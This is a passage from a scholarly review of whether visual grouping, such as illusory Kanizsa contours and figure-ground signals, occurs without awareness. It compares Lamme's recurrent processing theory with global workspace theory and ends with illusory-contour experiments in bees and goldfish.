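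Both the blink and the strong masks made people worse at detecting surfaces in the second target. The masks also reduced decoding at 264 milliseconds to chance, but the blink had no reliable effect on it. Some visual processing still occurred under masking, because a classifier could tell high-contrast from low-contrast arrangements at about 90 milliseconds. A later signal, at about 406 milliseconds, closely followed people's answers and fell during the blink. Fahrenfort and colleagues conclude that the brain completes perceptual integration before conscious access and without needing it.

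Two details weaken this conclusion. When the researchers trained the classifier on the first target instead of the separate task, the blink reliably reduced decoding at 264 milliseconds. The study also had only 11 participants, so the lack of a reliable reduction in the main analysis does not show that the signal was unaffected.

The comparison with masking had a bigger problem, because the masks reduced performance much more than the blink did. Any method that reduces performance to chance might abolish the signal. Fahrenfort and colleagues retested six participants with weaker masks, adjusted to impair performance about as much as the blink had. Decoding still fell along with performance. But they used masking and the blink in separate experiments, so they could not compare the two directly.

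### The same comparison with equal performance

Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with 30 people in *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*. They adjusted the contrast of the masks for each person until masking and the attentional blink impaired detection of an illusory triangle equally. People's confidence also separated their right answers from their wrong ones equally well in both conditions. The researchers analysed unaware and aware trials together, which avoids the errors caused by selecting trials people say they did not see.

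The display separated local contrast, collinearity and the illusion, which earlier Kanizsa figures had mixed together. Three notched discs formed an illusory triangle when their notches faced inwards. Three white circles with pairs of short lines attached formed a second triangle when the lines were aligned, but this one had no illusory surface. Turning the display upside down changed which places had high contrast. A classifier could therefore detect each of the three features separately.

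To isolate the illusion, Noorman and colleagues trained one classifier on the illusory triangle and another on the triangle of aligned lines, then tested both on the illusory triangle. Both triangles have aligned edges, so if the first classifier performs better, the difference should reflect something specific to the illusion.

| Feature decoded | Fahrenfort and colleagues: strong masks | Fahrenfort and colleagues: blink | Noorman and colleagues: matched masks | Noorman and colleagues: blink |
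|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local contrast (75–95 ms) | Preserved | Not tested separately | Almost unaffected | Unaffected |
| Collinearity (140–190 ms) | Not tested | Not tested | Reduced more | Reduced less |
| Illusory figure, early (200–264 ms) | At chance | No reliable loss in the main analysis | Reduced more | Reduced less |
| Illusion beyond collinearity (200–250 ms) | Not tested | Not tested | Not detected | Detected |
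| Illusory figure, late (375–475 ms) | Sharply reduced | Reduced | Reduced equally | Reduced equally |

In the new results, masking reduced the early illusion signal more than the blink did even when people performed equally well. This rules out the simplest objection to the earlier study, that the difference came from how hard the task was. The results also give a better reason to separate the early signal from report. If that signal had come only from triangles that people could detect, it should have been about the same in both conditions. The extra signal in the blink probably reflects processing that did not help people to answer.

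But the earlier conclusion was too strong, because with more participants, the blink clearly reduced the early illusion signal. This kind of inattention impairs some perceptual integration, but less than masking does.

The evidence about the illusion itself is weaker than the evidence about the overall difference. Noorman and colleagues write that masking abolished illusion-specific processing and that the blink did not affect it. The data were about five times more likely if the signal was absent under masking than if it was present, but only 2.8 times more likely if it was present in the blink than if it was absent. The direct test of whether the two conditions differed was just significant (p = 0.039), with a ratio of 2.2. The claim that the blink had no effect is based on a ratio of 2.3. Collinearity and the illusion as a whole survived the blink better than they survived masking, but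 the evidence for a completed illusory surface needs to be replicated.

The masks could also have affected the recordings directly, since three of them followed the target in quick succession and the brain's responses to them may have obscured its response to the triangle. No masks followed the target in the blink condition. The equal decoding scores at 375 to 475 milliseconds are evidence against a large effect of this kind, though the responses to the masks may have faded by then.

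Noorman and colleagues attribute the collinearity signal to sideways connections within visual areas and the illusion signal to feedback from higher ones. They base this on studies of brain anatomy and neural recordings, because scalp EEG cannot distinguish the two. If they are right, the pattern matches Lamme's explanation of why masking and inattention have different effects.

People detected the triangle better than chance in both conditions, so neither condition made them completely unaware of it. The experiment shows that an early grouping signal can exceed what people can report, but it doesn't show that the grouping was wholly unconscious.

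### Shapes hidden by flicker

Huang, Urale and colleagues (2023), in *The role of awareness in shaping responses in human visual cortex*, came closer to removing awareness altogether. They scanned people with fMRI while showing them squares and diamonds, each made of eight elements. The positions of the elements defined some of the shapes, and their tilt defined the others. The elements switched between light and dark either slowly enough to see or 120 times a second, so fast that the screen looked plain grey. Each shape stayed on for 15 seconds. The seven people in the main analysis almost always reported seeing nothing when the flicker was fast.

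Visible shapes produced activity in the parts of early visual cortex that corresponded to the elements, and the patterns were similar whatever the elements were like. Invisible shapes produced patterns that differed from one another and from those for visible shapes. Huang and colleagues infer that when people cannot see a shape, early visual cortex probably encodes only its local features.

This fits the failures to find unconscious shape priming with rapid flicker, but lack of awareness may not be the cause. Flicker this fast can weaken the signals from the elements before they reach any process that would group them. The study was also much less sensitive in higher visual areas, where it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.45 or more, so it could have missed a weak representation of the whole shape there.

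### Figure-ground signals under anaesthesia

The volunteers in all these experiments were conscious, so they may have experienced patterns they did not report. An anaesthetised animal presumably experiences nothing, so a grouping signal in its brain would be evidence of grouping in an unconscious system.

Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse (1998), in *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia*, recorded from V1 neurons in macaques viewing textured displays. In awake monkeys, these neurons respond more strongly to figures than to the background. Anaesthesia removed this difference but left the neurons' preferences for features such as orientation intact. The result is major support for the idea that figure-ground organisation accompanies consciousness. However, anaesthetics change how neurons communicate throughout the brain, so they could disable both figure-ground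 processing and consciousness even if neither depends on the other.

A later study did find a figure-ground difference under anaesthesia. In *Contextual modulation revealed by optical imaging exhibits figural asymmetry*, Zarella and Ts’o (2017) inferred neural activity in five anaesthetised macaques from changes in the light reflected by their exposed cortex. The monkeys' eyes faced a screen of drifting stripes, where a patch about two degrees wide differed from its surroundings in the tilt or direction of motion of its stripes. Compared with a uniform field of stripes, these displays increased activity in the parts of V1 and V2 that represented the patch, but not in the parts that represented the background. This difference appeared in all five animals.

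This may not contradict the earlier result, because the activity can increase without the brain treating the patch as a figure. Many V1 neurons respond less when the pattern that excites them extends far beyond the small area of the visual field they respond to. This suppression is weaker at the patch, where the surrounding stripes are different, than deep in the background, where they match. A useful control would be a small region that awake monkeys see as a hole in a larger figure. If activity still increased there, the increase would reflect contrast with the surroundings and not figure-ground assignment. The method also took about a second to register a change, so it could not show whether the increase had the delay of about 100 milliseconds that Lamme found in awake monkeys.

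The evidence on illusory contours is also divided. Some recordings from anaesthetised animals suggest that neurons respond to these contours, but Banica and Schwarzkopf argue that their own study challenges those reports, because they found no illusory contour when the discs meant to produce it were unseen. Both results can be right if the brain still links edges under anaesthesia but does not form surfaces.

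Even the simpler explanation of Zarella and Ts'o's result matters for RPT. Suppression from the surroundings may depend partly on sideways connections within V1, which count as recurrent on a broad definition. If these connections remain active under anaesthesia, then not every kind of recurrence in a sensory area is enough for consciousness. This would not affect a version of the theory that requires feedback from higher areas.

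## Whether unattended grouping is unconscious or only unreported

Much of the evidence for grouping without reported awareness comes from experiments on inattention. Lamme thinks the participants experienced the patterns they denied noticing but did not gain access to them. Global workspace theorists think the participants did not experience the patterns at all. Both sides accept most of the results, so they disagree mainly about where in visual processing consciousness begins.

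### Lamme's argument

The case Lamme makes in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Inattention leaves visual functions intact, including grouping and figure-ground assignment.
2. Masking and flash suppression spare the extraction of features but abolish perceptual organisation.
3. Conscious seeing begins where the visual system organises features, not where attention and report begin.
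4. People therefore experience an unattended scene as an organised scene, even if they cannot report it.

The claim about inattention has reasonable support. Neurons in V1, for example, respond less strongly to unattended lines but remain just as selective for their orientation. However, the unattended squares had no effect among dots of another colour, and the attentional blink weakened the early signal of an illusory triangle. The claim about masking has exceptions too, since masked rows and columns can prime responses. The argument therefore works only for groupings that survive inattention but not masking.

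A workspace theorist can accept the other two premises and still reject the conclusion by denying the premise about where conscious seeing begins. Lamme defends that premise partly by comparing unattended squares with masked ones. Someone who misses an unattended square can see it by attending to it, whereas no effort will reveal a well-masked one. This suggests that the visual system has good information about the unattended square, but not that the person experienced anything before attending.

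Lamme's main argument is that perceptual organisation could explain the unity of what we see. In a public debate reported by Mudrik, Boly and colleagues (2025) in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, he pointed out that the brain has 30 to 40 visual areas, each handling different information, yet people see a single scene. He sees no way for broadcasting or higher-order thought to explain this. Stanislas Dehaene, a leading workspace theorist, replied that a theory of consciousness need only explain what makes some organised percepts conscious and others not. Lamme himself notes that the eye contributes to seeing without generating experience, and a workspace theorist can say the same about grouping.

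Lamme also argues that if a global workspace merged all kinds of processing, knowing that a figure was an illusion should make the illusion disappear. A workspace theorist can answer that making a percept available to reasoning does not mean that reasoning can change it.

Recordings from monkeys provide more direct support. The recurrent signal in visual cortex was related to how visible a figure was, but it no longer matched the monkeys' reports when their decision criterion changed. The signal is therefore unlikely to be just a by-product of reporting. It could still belong to a stage that prepares a figure for conscious perception.

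### Memory for more than people can report

Experiments on very brief memory offer another kind of evidence. In 1960 George Sperling flashed 12 letters in three rows, and people could report about four of them. When a tone just after the letters disappeared indicated which row to report, people could name about three of its four letters. They did not know in advance which row they would have to report, so about nine letters must have been available when the tone sounded.

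Block takes this as evidence that experience exceeds access. According to *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement*, he argues that participants experienced all the letters but could report only a few. People say that they saw the whole display, and they can give details of whichever row the tone indicates, but the system that holds information for reasoning and report has room for only about four items. Block concludes that they experienced the shapes of letters that never reached that system.

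Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme (2003), in *Large capacity storage of integrated objects before change blindness*, found that such memories can outlast the picture by more than a second. People looked for a change in a rectangle's orientation between two textured displays separated by a 1.6-second grey screen. A cue to the relevant rectangle helped at any time during the grey screen, but not once the second display had appeared. Cueing a wrong rectangle first did not impair performance, so unattended rectangles remained available. The cue also worked when either size or orientation could change, which suggests that people retained whole figures.

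Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008) found that a flash of light did not affect this fragile memory, but an irrelevant pattern in the same place erased it. Lamme therefore explains change blindness, in which people miss large changes between two views of a scene, as a failure of memory. In his account, the second view overwrites the first before people can compare them.

*Non-Attended Representations are Perceptual Rather than Unconscious in Nature* (Vandenbroucke, Sligte and colleagues, 2012) tested whether fragile memory contains grouped figures. Twenty people saw eight figures for half a second. Each figure had four notched discs that either formed an illusory triangle or did not. A line marked one figure, and people judged whether that figure was the same in a second display. When a figure changed, two of its discs rotated, which made an illusory triangle point the other way. A second experiment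 used red discs on a grey background that looked equally bright, which greatly weakens the illusion without changing the arrangement of the discs.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the first experiment, and the benefit of the triangle arrangement in both.

| When the line appeared | Illusory triangles | Control figures | Benefit, in points | Benefit with weakened illusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
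| 33 ms after the first display ended | 76.5 | 61.7 | 14.8 | 8.5 |
| 1 second after it ended | 69.9 | 56.0 | 13.9 | 8.2 |
| Just after the second display appeared | 63.9 | 53.8 | 10.1 | 7.5 |

The illusion helped most when the line appeared before the second display could overwrite fragile memory. When the illusion was weakened, the timing of the line did not reliably change how much the illusion helped. Vandenbroucke and colleagues infer that the triangles had formed before the line drew attention to one of them.

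The extra memory was modest. If people either remembered a figure or guessed, the number of figures available to them was:

figures available = 8 × (2 × proportion correct − 1)

For illusory triangles, this gives 3.2 figures when the line appeared after one second and 2.2 when it appeared after the second display. Fragile memory added about one triangle to what working memory held. People may have experienced more than this while the figures were on the screen, but the task measures only what they retained. The contrast with the weakened illusion is also uncertain, because a direct comparison of the two experiments was not significant (p = 0.256), though it became borderline when the researchers combined the two earlier cues.

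Even if fragile memory contains illusory triangles, it may not be conscious. Harris and colleagues found that people did not see a Kanizsa triangle when flash suppression hid its discs. Vandenbroucke and colleagues infer from this that forming the illusion probably requires conscious processing, but they concede that other evidence conflicts with this and that their own result cannot settle the question. To argue that fragile memory is conscious, they assume a link between grouping and consciousness that they would need to establish.

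Retaining information about a stimulus does not by itself show that a person experienced it either. Bergström and Eriksson (2015), in *The conjunction of non-consciously perceived object identity and spatial position*, hid stimuli with flash suppression and found that people still performed better than chance after 5 or 15 seconds. A cue given after the stimulus might also create the experience it seems to reveal. Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016), in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, directed people's attention to a striped patch after it had disappeared. The cue improved judgements of the patch's tilt almost entirely by reducing how often people guessed. This may mean that some people became conscious of the patch only after it was gone.

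Participants in memory experiments know that every figure may be relevant, and they try to remember as many as they can. In inattentional blindness experiments, participants don't expect the background pattern, and those who miss it say they noticed none. The memory experiments therefore give stronger support to the claim that people see more than they can fully report than to the claim that people experience patterns they deny noticing.

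### Preconscious states and partial awareness

Global workspace theory classifies a strong but unattended stimulus as preconscious. The activity it evokes may include local interactions within sensory areas, but the stimulus remains unconscious unless attention brings it into the workspace, a distributed network that includes frontal and parietal areas. The theory calls a masked stimulus subliminal because its signal is too weak to enter the workspace even with attention. These two categories are close to Lamme's distinction between inattention and masking. Both accounts allow that preconscious processing involves grouping, but they disagree about whether it comes with experience.

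Workspace theorists explain the apparent richness of Sperling's display as an illusion. People find detail wherever they direct their attention, so they assume they were already experiencing all of it. Sid Kouider and colleagues propose a less drastic alternative called partial awareness. A person may be aware of a stimulus at one level of detail but not another, for example seeing that a display contains letters without seeing the exact shape of each one. Expectations can then fill in what is missing.

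De Gardelle, Kouider and colleagues tested this by putting false letters in rows that people did not have to report. People did not notice the false letters, which suggests that they had not experienced the exact shapes in those rows. Vandenbroucke and colleagues object that a mask followed the letters and may have erased the fragile memory of them. Participants had an average of 1.47 letters per row available, about half as many as in Sperling's experiment. Failure to notice a false letter in an uncued row is therefore weak evidence about what people saw at the time.

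Partial awareness fits some of the grouping experiments well. The people who could not report columns or rows of background dots could usually name the dots' colours, so they may have experienced the coloured dots but not their arrangement. Melanie Boly, speaking for integrated information theory in the debate, similarly suggested that people may be conscious of an unattended stimulus's simple features but not its category. Lamme could reply that colours are easier to remember than arrangements, but he would then have to explain why the property people fail to report is the one that grouping adds.

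The residual sensitivity found by Nartker and colleagues suggests that some people who deny noticing a pattern may also have had faint access to it. If so, their responses show neither unconscious grouping nor experience without access.

### One kind of consciousness or two

Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, argue that Block was wrong to treat phenomenal and access consciousness as separate types. They propose that a state is conscious only if its content has a format suitable for experience, which perceptual organisation might provide, and some system gains access to that content, perhaps through global broadcasting. On this view, unattended columns have the right format but remain unconscious until the person gains access to them. People can experience more than they report, because reporting takes an extra step, but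 they cannot experience more than they access.

This gives RPT and workspace theory complementary roles and removes the need to distinguish an experience that nobody has access to from unconscious processing. But the proposal does not refute Lamme. Phillips's *In defense of a distinction* replies that Block's distinction can easily be restated as two conditions, and that Block claims a state can meet one without the other. That claim may be false, but Phillips argues that researchers cannot disprove it "by conceptual fiat", that is, by defining consciousness to include access.

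The proposal also doesn't define access clearly enough to classify the grouping experiments. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues describe access as integration with other systems that allows at least a minimal influence on thought or behaviour, but they leave open which systems must gain access. Unnoticed dots influence how long a line looks, and masked rows speed up a key press. If any such influence counts as access, even masked primes could qualify as conscious. But if access requires flexible use in reasoning or deliberate action, neither kind of grouping clearly meets that requirement.

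Lamme wants a definition of consciousness that does not depend on attention or thought. He separates whether processing is feedforward or recurrent from how far a signal travels through the brain. A masked stimulus can reach frontal areas and help a person withhold an action without becoming conscious, while in his view recurrent processing confined to visual areas can produce experience. The masking evidence suggests that frontal activity is not enough for consciousness. Workspace theorists can accept this, because they require a self-sustaining burst of activity that shares information widely, not just a signal that reaches frontal areas.

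### What each reading does to the grouping evidence

The same experiments support different conclusions depending on whether consciousness requires access.

| Evidence | If consciousness requires access | If Lamme is right |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed dots bias line judgements; unnoticed columns affect another task | Unconscious grouping | Experienced but unreported grouping |
| Early brain signals of unnoticed squares, textures and Kanizsa figures | Unconscious grouping | Experienced but unreported grouping |
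| Neglect patients bisect illusory figures whose left-hand discs they miss | Unconscious grouping | Probably experienced but unreported grouping |
| Masked rows, columns and corners prime responses | Unconscious grouping, if people were unaware of the primes | A problem for RPT, if people were unaware of the primes |
| The same patterns fail to prime under CFS | No sign of unconscious grouping | What RPT predicts, though weak signals could also explain it |
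| A figure-like response in anaesthetised monkeys | Possibly unconscious grouping | A possible problem for RPT, unless the response only reflects local contrast |

On Lamme's reading, nothing in the first three rows can count against RPT. In the debate, he named two findings that would: conscious experience without recurrent processing, and recurrent processing of information that a person is not conscious of, once researchers have ruled out inattention and anything else that might only block access or report. This condition excludes all studies of inattention and leaves masking, suppression and anaesthesia as the main tests.

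Even those tests are less strict than they sound. Lamme concedes that some recurrent processing almost certainly continues in deeply unconscious people and that it also occurs in the spinal cord. RPT therefore has to specify which kind of recurrence matters and how much is necessary. Lamme originally required feedback to reach V1 but no longer does. Until the theory is more specific, its defenders can dismiss a case of unconscious recurrence as too limited or of the wrong kind.

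### Whether the argument is circular

Lamme looks for the functions that might generate conscious vision by excluding any that also occur without conscious sensation. Grouping occurs under inattention, so this method excludes it unless people are conscious of the unattended patterns. Lamme thinks they are, mainly because their visual systems have organised the patterns. In this part of the argument, he uses grouping to decide who is conscious of a pattern and then counts those people as evidence that grouping accompanies consciousness.

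Some of his evidence avoids this circularity. Both sides agree that people are conscious of a clearly visible pattern they are attending to, and that they are not conscious of one under deep anaesthesia or complete masking. Figure-ground signals are present in the first case and largely absent in the others, which supports a link to consciousness without assuming anything about inattention. But access is also present in the first case and absent in the others, so these cases support workspace theory equally well. Inattention could distinguish the theories because grouping continues while access fails, but the two sides disagree about what people experience during inattention.

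Lamme accepts that reports cannot settle whether unattended grouping is unconscious or only unreported. In 2006 he proposed giving neural findings equal weight with behaviour, even if the resulting definition of consciousness conflicts with introspection. During the debate he compared this approach with quantum physics, where scientists accepted strange claims because the evidence required it. Stephen Fleming, who defended higher-order theories, replied that a strange claim in physics can reveal something about the world, whereas in this field it may mean that researchers are no longer explaining the experience they set out to explain. Mudrik, Boly and colleagues warn that some claims on all sides may become almost tautological, because one theory's definitions make them true.

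Phillips argues in *Better methods won’t achieve consensus in consciousness science* that better measures will not settle the question either, because each side can consistently explain the same responses. Lamme's proposal is still a legitimate scientific strategy if RPT explains enough about conscious vision to justify redefining it. So far, RPT's main advantage is that it explains unity, which Dehaene does not think a theory of consciousness has to do. A researcher can adopt organised vision as a working definition of visual experience, but cannot then cite unattended grouping as independent evidence for it.

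## Which kinds of grouping depend on awareness

Masked rows of circles can prime a response, but a masked diamond made of small stars apparently can't. Awareness may therefore matter for some kinds of grouping but not others, and researchers have proposed several ways to separate the two. "Awareness" here means what people can report, because that is what most of the experiments measure.

### Base and incremental grouping

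Pieter Roelfsema distinguishes kinds of grouping by how neurons do it. In base grouping, a single neuron responds to a combination of features. A neuron that fires only for red vertical lines groups the colour with the orientation, and one that fires for zebras groups a head, legs, a torso and stripes. Even a neuron that prefers tilted lines does base grouping, because its preference comes from pooling signals from points in a row. The wiring is already in place, so the feedforward sweep is enough for base grouping.

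Base grouping is limited because the possible combinations of features far outnumber the neurons in the visual brain, as Roelfsema (2023) explains in *Solving the binding problem*. Probably no neuron responds only to one particular zebra in one particular pose, so working out which contours belong to that zebra requires incremental grouping. Neurons that respond to one part of the object raise their firing rate, and the increase spreads through sideways and feedback connections to neurons that respond to other parts. The spread follows the Gestalt cues, passing between parts that are connected, collinear or similar in colour.

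The extra activity in V1 takes time to spread. When monkeys traced a curve, the activity appeared after about 113 milliseconds for the start of the curve and about 240 milliseconds for a part near its end. People also take longer to decide whether two marks lie on the same object when the marks are further apart.

Mice need the later activity to separate figure from ground. Kirchberger and colleagues used light to silence V1 at different times. Silencing the whole response left the mice almost blind. When silencing began just after the feedforward response, the mice could still detect a striped patch on plain grey but could not pick out a textured figure from a textured background.

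Lamme ties incremental grouping to consciousness because its signal, an extra response in V1, seems to vary with visibility. The extra response to a textured square disappears when a mask follows within about 50 milliseconds, and monkeys then cannot find the square. In an experiment by Hans Supèr and colleagues, monkeys looked towards a square if there was one and otherwise kept their eyes still. They missed about 8 per cent of the squares, and on those trials the extra response was absent.

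If Lamme is right, a well-hidden pattern should produce base grouping only. Masked squares made of four separate corners don't fit this prediction, because they primed responses while the corners alone had no effect. A defender of Lamme could say that squares are so familiar that some neurons respond directly to the four corners together. Ruling this out would require unfamiliar arrangements that no neuron could already represent, but the masking experiments mostly used rows, squares and diamonds.

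Lamme's use of the distinction also conflicts with Roelfsema's own theory. Roelfsema equates the spread of extra activity with attention spreading over an object, suggests that it may correspond to broadcasting in the global workspace, and argues that it can happen for only one object at a time. On his theory, columns of dots in an unattended background should not undergo incremental grouping. The columns support Lamme's claim that incremental grouping survives inattention only if they group incrementally rather than by base grouping, and in that case Roelfsema is wrong to equate incremental grouping with attention.

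### Clusters, shapes and hidden edges

Another proposal is that clustering can happen without awareness but shape formation requires it. The masked rows and stars fit this proposal, but the four-cornered squares again do not. Aligned edges may explain the difference, but the notched discs of a Kanizsa square also have aligned edges, and they produced no detectable contour when rapid flicker hid the discs.

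One proposal is that local completion of partly covered shapes can happen without awareness, while global completion, which depends on symmetry, requires it. As predicted, the unseen disc with two bites showed local completion and the unseen octagon showed no global completion. But the unseen star didn't show the local completion that the proposal predicted. Driver's neglect patient is also a counterexample to the idea that processing symmetry requires awareness, because he responded to symmetry that he could not reliably judge.

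### Windows of integration

In *Information integration without awareness*, Mudrik, Faivre and Koch (2014) propose more broadly that unconscious integration works only over small windows. An integration window is the greatest separation in space, time or meaning across which the brain can combine two things into one representation. For meaning, a larger window means a more complex relation. In the version of the proposal based on workspace theory, an unconscious signal fades with distance and time, while feedback sustains a conscious one.

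They suggested a test using four tilted bars, three leaning 45 degrees one way and one leaning 45 degrees the other way. The two central bars have opposite tilts. People who see the bars should average all four, while people who don't should average only the central pair:

seen: (45 + 45 + 45 − 45) ÷ 4 = 22.5 degrees

unseen: (45 − 45) ÷ 2 = 0 degrees

The aftereffect of looking at the bars would show which average the visual system had computed.

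Mudrik and colleagues also propose that familiar combinations depend less on awareness than new ones do. In one experiment they cite, masked chess positions primed judgements about whether the king was under threat, but only in expert players. Base grouping could explain this if practice gives experts neurons that respond to whole positions.

Later tests of integration across space have had mixed results. Van Opstal and Rooyakkers (2022), in *Unconscious information integration*, replicated an earlier masked-priming result and found that integration depended on the size of the area containing the information. This directly supports the idea that spatial extent matters, although spreading items out can also move them into peripheral vision, which is poorer than vision at the centre of gaze.

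A less encouraging review by some of the original proposers, *Windows of Integration Hypothesis Revisited* (Hirschhorn, Kahane and colleagues, 2021), found that studies generally reported unconscious integration over less than 3 degrees of visual angle but disagreed about distances above 4 degrees. The Haifa grids of circles primed responses under masking but not under CFS, although they measured 4.25 degrees in both conditions. A Kanizsa figure 12.6 degrees across produced its characteristic brain activity under inattention, while one only 1.4 degrees across showed no sign of a surface under CFS. Distance cannot explain these differences. The few studies that varied distance mostly got the same result at every size, but the sizes were close together.

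The evidence is also mixed on whether the window for integration over time shrinks without awareness. Faivre and Koch varied the timing of moving displays and found that the window shrank when people did not see the displays. But *Windows of Integration Hypothesis Revisited* covers two studies that reported unconscious integration over 1.3 and 3.3 seconds. In *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, small offsets between lines in a moving stream combined automatically across as much as 450 milliseconds. This last result is a weaker objection than it seems, because people attended to the stream, and Mudrik and colleagues exclude cases where people see the stimuli and are unaware only of combining them.

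The evidence for the account is strongest when grouping depends on meaning. Dan Biderman and colleagues showed people an ambiguous character that could be a B or a 13. Unseen numbers or letters beside it influenced which one people saw, but unseen letters that would have made a word with it did not. In two large experiments, Tal and Mudrik (2024) could not reproduce a 2012 result suggesting that people can follow invisible instructions to do arithmetic. In *Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness* (2025), seeing a pair of related pictures, such as a camera and a tripod, primed people's judgements about other pairs. When masks hid the related pictures, there was no convincing evidence that people processed the relation.

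These failures support the claim that complex integration needs awareness. But some also remove evidence cited in the 2014 proposal for how much integration could happen without awareness. They provide little evidence about rows and squares, which people can group without knowing what anything means.

### The results by method

The table covers anaesthetised animals and people who reported no awareness of the grouping. It includes rapid flicker because the experiments on completion used it. "Untested" means that none of the studies behind the table gives usable evidence. The time a stimulus takes to emerge from CFS doesn't count as evidence here.

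| Grouping | Inattention | Masking | CFS | Rapid flicker | Anaesthesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base grouping, such as line orientation | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Rows and columns | Present | Present | Absent | Untested | Untested |
| Contours of aligned segments | Mixed | Mixed | Untested | Untested | Mixed |
| Squares made of corners or short lines | Present | Present | Absent | Untested | Untested |
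| Large shapes made of small elements | Mixed | Mixed | Untested | Absent | Untested |
| Kanizsa figures | Mixed | Mixed | Absent | Absent | Mixed |
| Local completion | Untested | Untested | Untested | Mixed | Untested |
| Global completion | Untested | Untested | Untested | Absent | Untested |
| Figure-ground assignment | Present | Absent | Untested | Untested | Mixed |

Several cells marked "present" depend on people's reports of what they saw, and the inattention result for squares includes data from a few people who noticed them. "Absent" means that researchers tested for the grouping and found no sign of it, which is weak evidence where the studies were small. The result for contours under masking is mixed partly because Pitts and colleagues did not find the evidence of integration that they had found under inattention. Under anaesthesia, neurons with neighbouring receptive fields still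 influence one another, but longer-range effects have mostly appeared only in awake monkeys.

Whether grouping occurs without awareness depends at least as much on the method used to prevent awareness as on the type of grouping. At least some studies have found each type tested under inattention, but no type beyond base grouping has been found consistently under CFS or flicker. Results under masking fall in between.

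### Awareness or signal strength

Lamme can explain much of this by saying that people experience unattended patterns but not masked or suppressed ones. The methods also differ in how much of the visual signal they leave intact, which would produce a similar ordering even if awareness played no part. Mudrik and colleagues acknowledge that most ways of removing awareness also weaken the stimulus.

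The experiments on related pictures have this problem. Seen and unseen pairs both appeared for 33 milliseconds, but the mask came 200 milliseconds after the seen pairs disappeared and only 17 milliseconds after the unseen ones. The researchers also adjusted the contrast of the unseen pictures and their masks to make the pictures harder to see. People may have failed to process the relation between the unseen pictures because they were unaware of them, or because the mask arrived too soon.

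Some groupings take longer than others. Robert Hess and colleagues alternated a contour with a display in which every element had turned by 90 degrees, and measured how fast the alternation had to be before people could no longer find the contour. The limit ranged from 12 alternations a second down to one, depending on the angle between neighbouring elements, which implies that integration took between about 80 milliseconds and a second. A mask that lets fast groupings finish but stops slow ones would make the slow ones appear to depend on awareness, even if they only need more time.

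One way to separate the explanations is to vary the signal while keeping reported awareness about the same. The Haifa comparison of masking with CFS and Noorman and colleagues' comparison of masking with the attentional blink both came close to this. In both, grouping differed more between the methods than reported awareness or detection did.

The opposite approach keeps the display the same while awareness changes. In Pitts and colleagues' experiment, the early response to the squares was about the same size before and after people learned the squares were there. The main contrary evidence comes from Supèr's monkeys, whose figure signal disappeared when they missed a square in an unchanged display. But a weak visual response on those trials could have caused both the miss and the loss of the signal.

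None of the proposed divisions between kinds of grouping therefore matches reported awareness closely. Processing time and signal strength explain more of the results, particularly the difference between masking and CFS, but awareness could also play a role in the slower groupings. To test this, researchers need a strong, lasting visual signal that both sides agree the person does not experience. Inattention, masking and anaesthesia are all inadequate for this test. Masks cut processing short, anaesthetics affect much more than awareness, and Lamme thinks people experience unattended patterns.

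## Illusory contours in insects, fish and birds

An animal can't tell an experimenter whether it sees a Kanizsa triangle, so researchers use transfer tests. They reward the animal for choosing one real shape over another, such as an outlined triangle over an outlined square. Once it chooses reliably, they occasionally replace the outlines with notched discs that produce an illusory triangle and an illusory square. If the animal still prefers the triangle, it has detected some resemblance between the new display and the shape it learned.

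The resemblance may come from the discs themselves rather than an illusory shape, since a Kanizsa triangle has three discs and a square has four, and the triangle's notches are narrower. Researchers therefore also use control figures, turning the discs as in the human experiments or closing each notch with a thin line. An animal that relies on the number or position of the discs should do just as well with these controls, while one that links edges across the gaps should do worse.

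### Honeybees

Van Hateren, Srinivasan and Wait (1990), in *Pattern recognition in bees*, trained honeybees to fly into a Y-shaped tunnel and choose between two patterns whose stripes leaned in opposite directions. One direction led to sugar water. The researchers kept switching between ten random sets of stripes, so the bees could learn a direction but not a particular picture. The bees chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, and 81 per cent of the time in tests with broken bars. The bees didn't need to group the pieces of a broken bar, because each piece leaned the same way as the whole bar.

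The Kanizsa test did require something more. Four notched discs formed a long illusory rectangle that leaned one way or the other, and in the control each disc was turned by 90 degrees. Turning the discs left their positions unchanged, along with the number of edges in each direction. The bees chose correctly on 62 per cent of 275 visits with the illusory rectangles, 51 per cent of 241 visits with the turned discs and 80 per cent of 89 visits with real white rectangles. Compared with guessing, the illusory rectangles helped less than half as much as the real ones:

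(62 − 50) ÷ (80 − 50) = 0.4

The difference between the illusory rectangles and the control was 11 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 20 if every visit is treated as independent. But each experiment started with only four to seven bees, and each bee made many visits, so the result is less certain for bees in general. Van Hateren and colleagues call the result preliminary and do not claim that bees see illusory contours as people do.

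Later results were mixed. *Seeing more than meets the eye* (Nieder, 2002) reviews experiments by Adrian Horridge and colleagues with another kind of illusory contour, in which parallel lines on one side of a border are shifted so they don't meet those on the other. People see an edge where the lines break off. Bees trained on these illusory edges transferred what they had learned to real bars and stripes, but bees trained on real stripes did not transfer it to the illusory edges. The lines were close to the finest that bees can resolve, which may have weakened the illusion. Horridge's group also recorded from one dragonfly neuron that responded to both real and illusory edges. The evidence on insects remains thin. *Illusional Perspective across Humans and Bees* reports that a literature search up to December 2021 found only 11 studies of visual illusions in arthropods.

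### Goldfish, splitfins and sharks

Wyzisk and Neumeyer (2007), in *Perception of illusory surfaces and contours in goldfish*, trained three goldfish to choose a black outline triangle over an outline square. The fish then chose a Kanizsa triangle over a Kanizsa square about 70 per cent of the time. When a thin line closed the notch in each disc, which weakens or removes the illusion for people, they chose the triangle only about 44 per cent of the time. The fish also had no clear preference when filled discs replaced the notched ones, so they weren't relying on the number or layout of the discs. Wyzisk and Neumeyer conclude that goldfish can perceive the illusory shapes.

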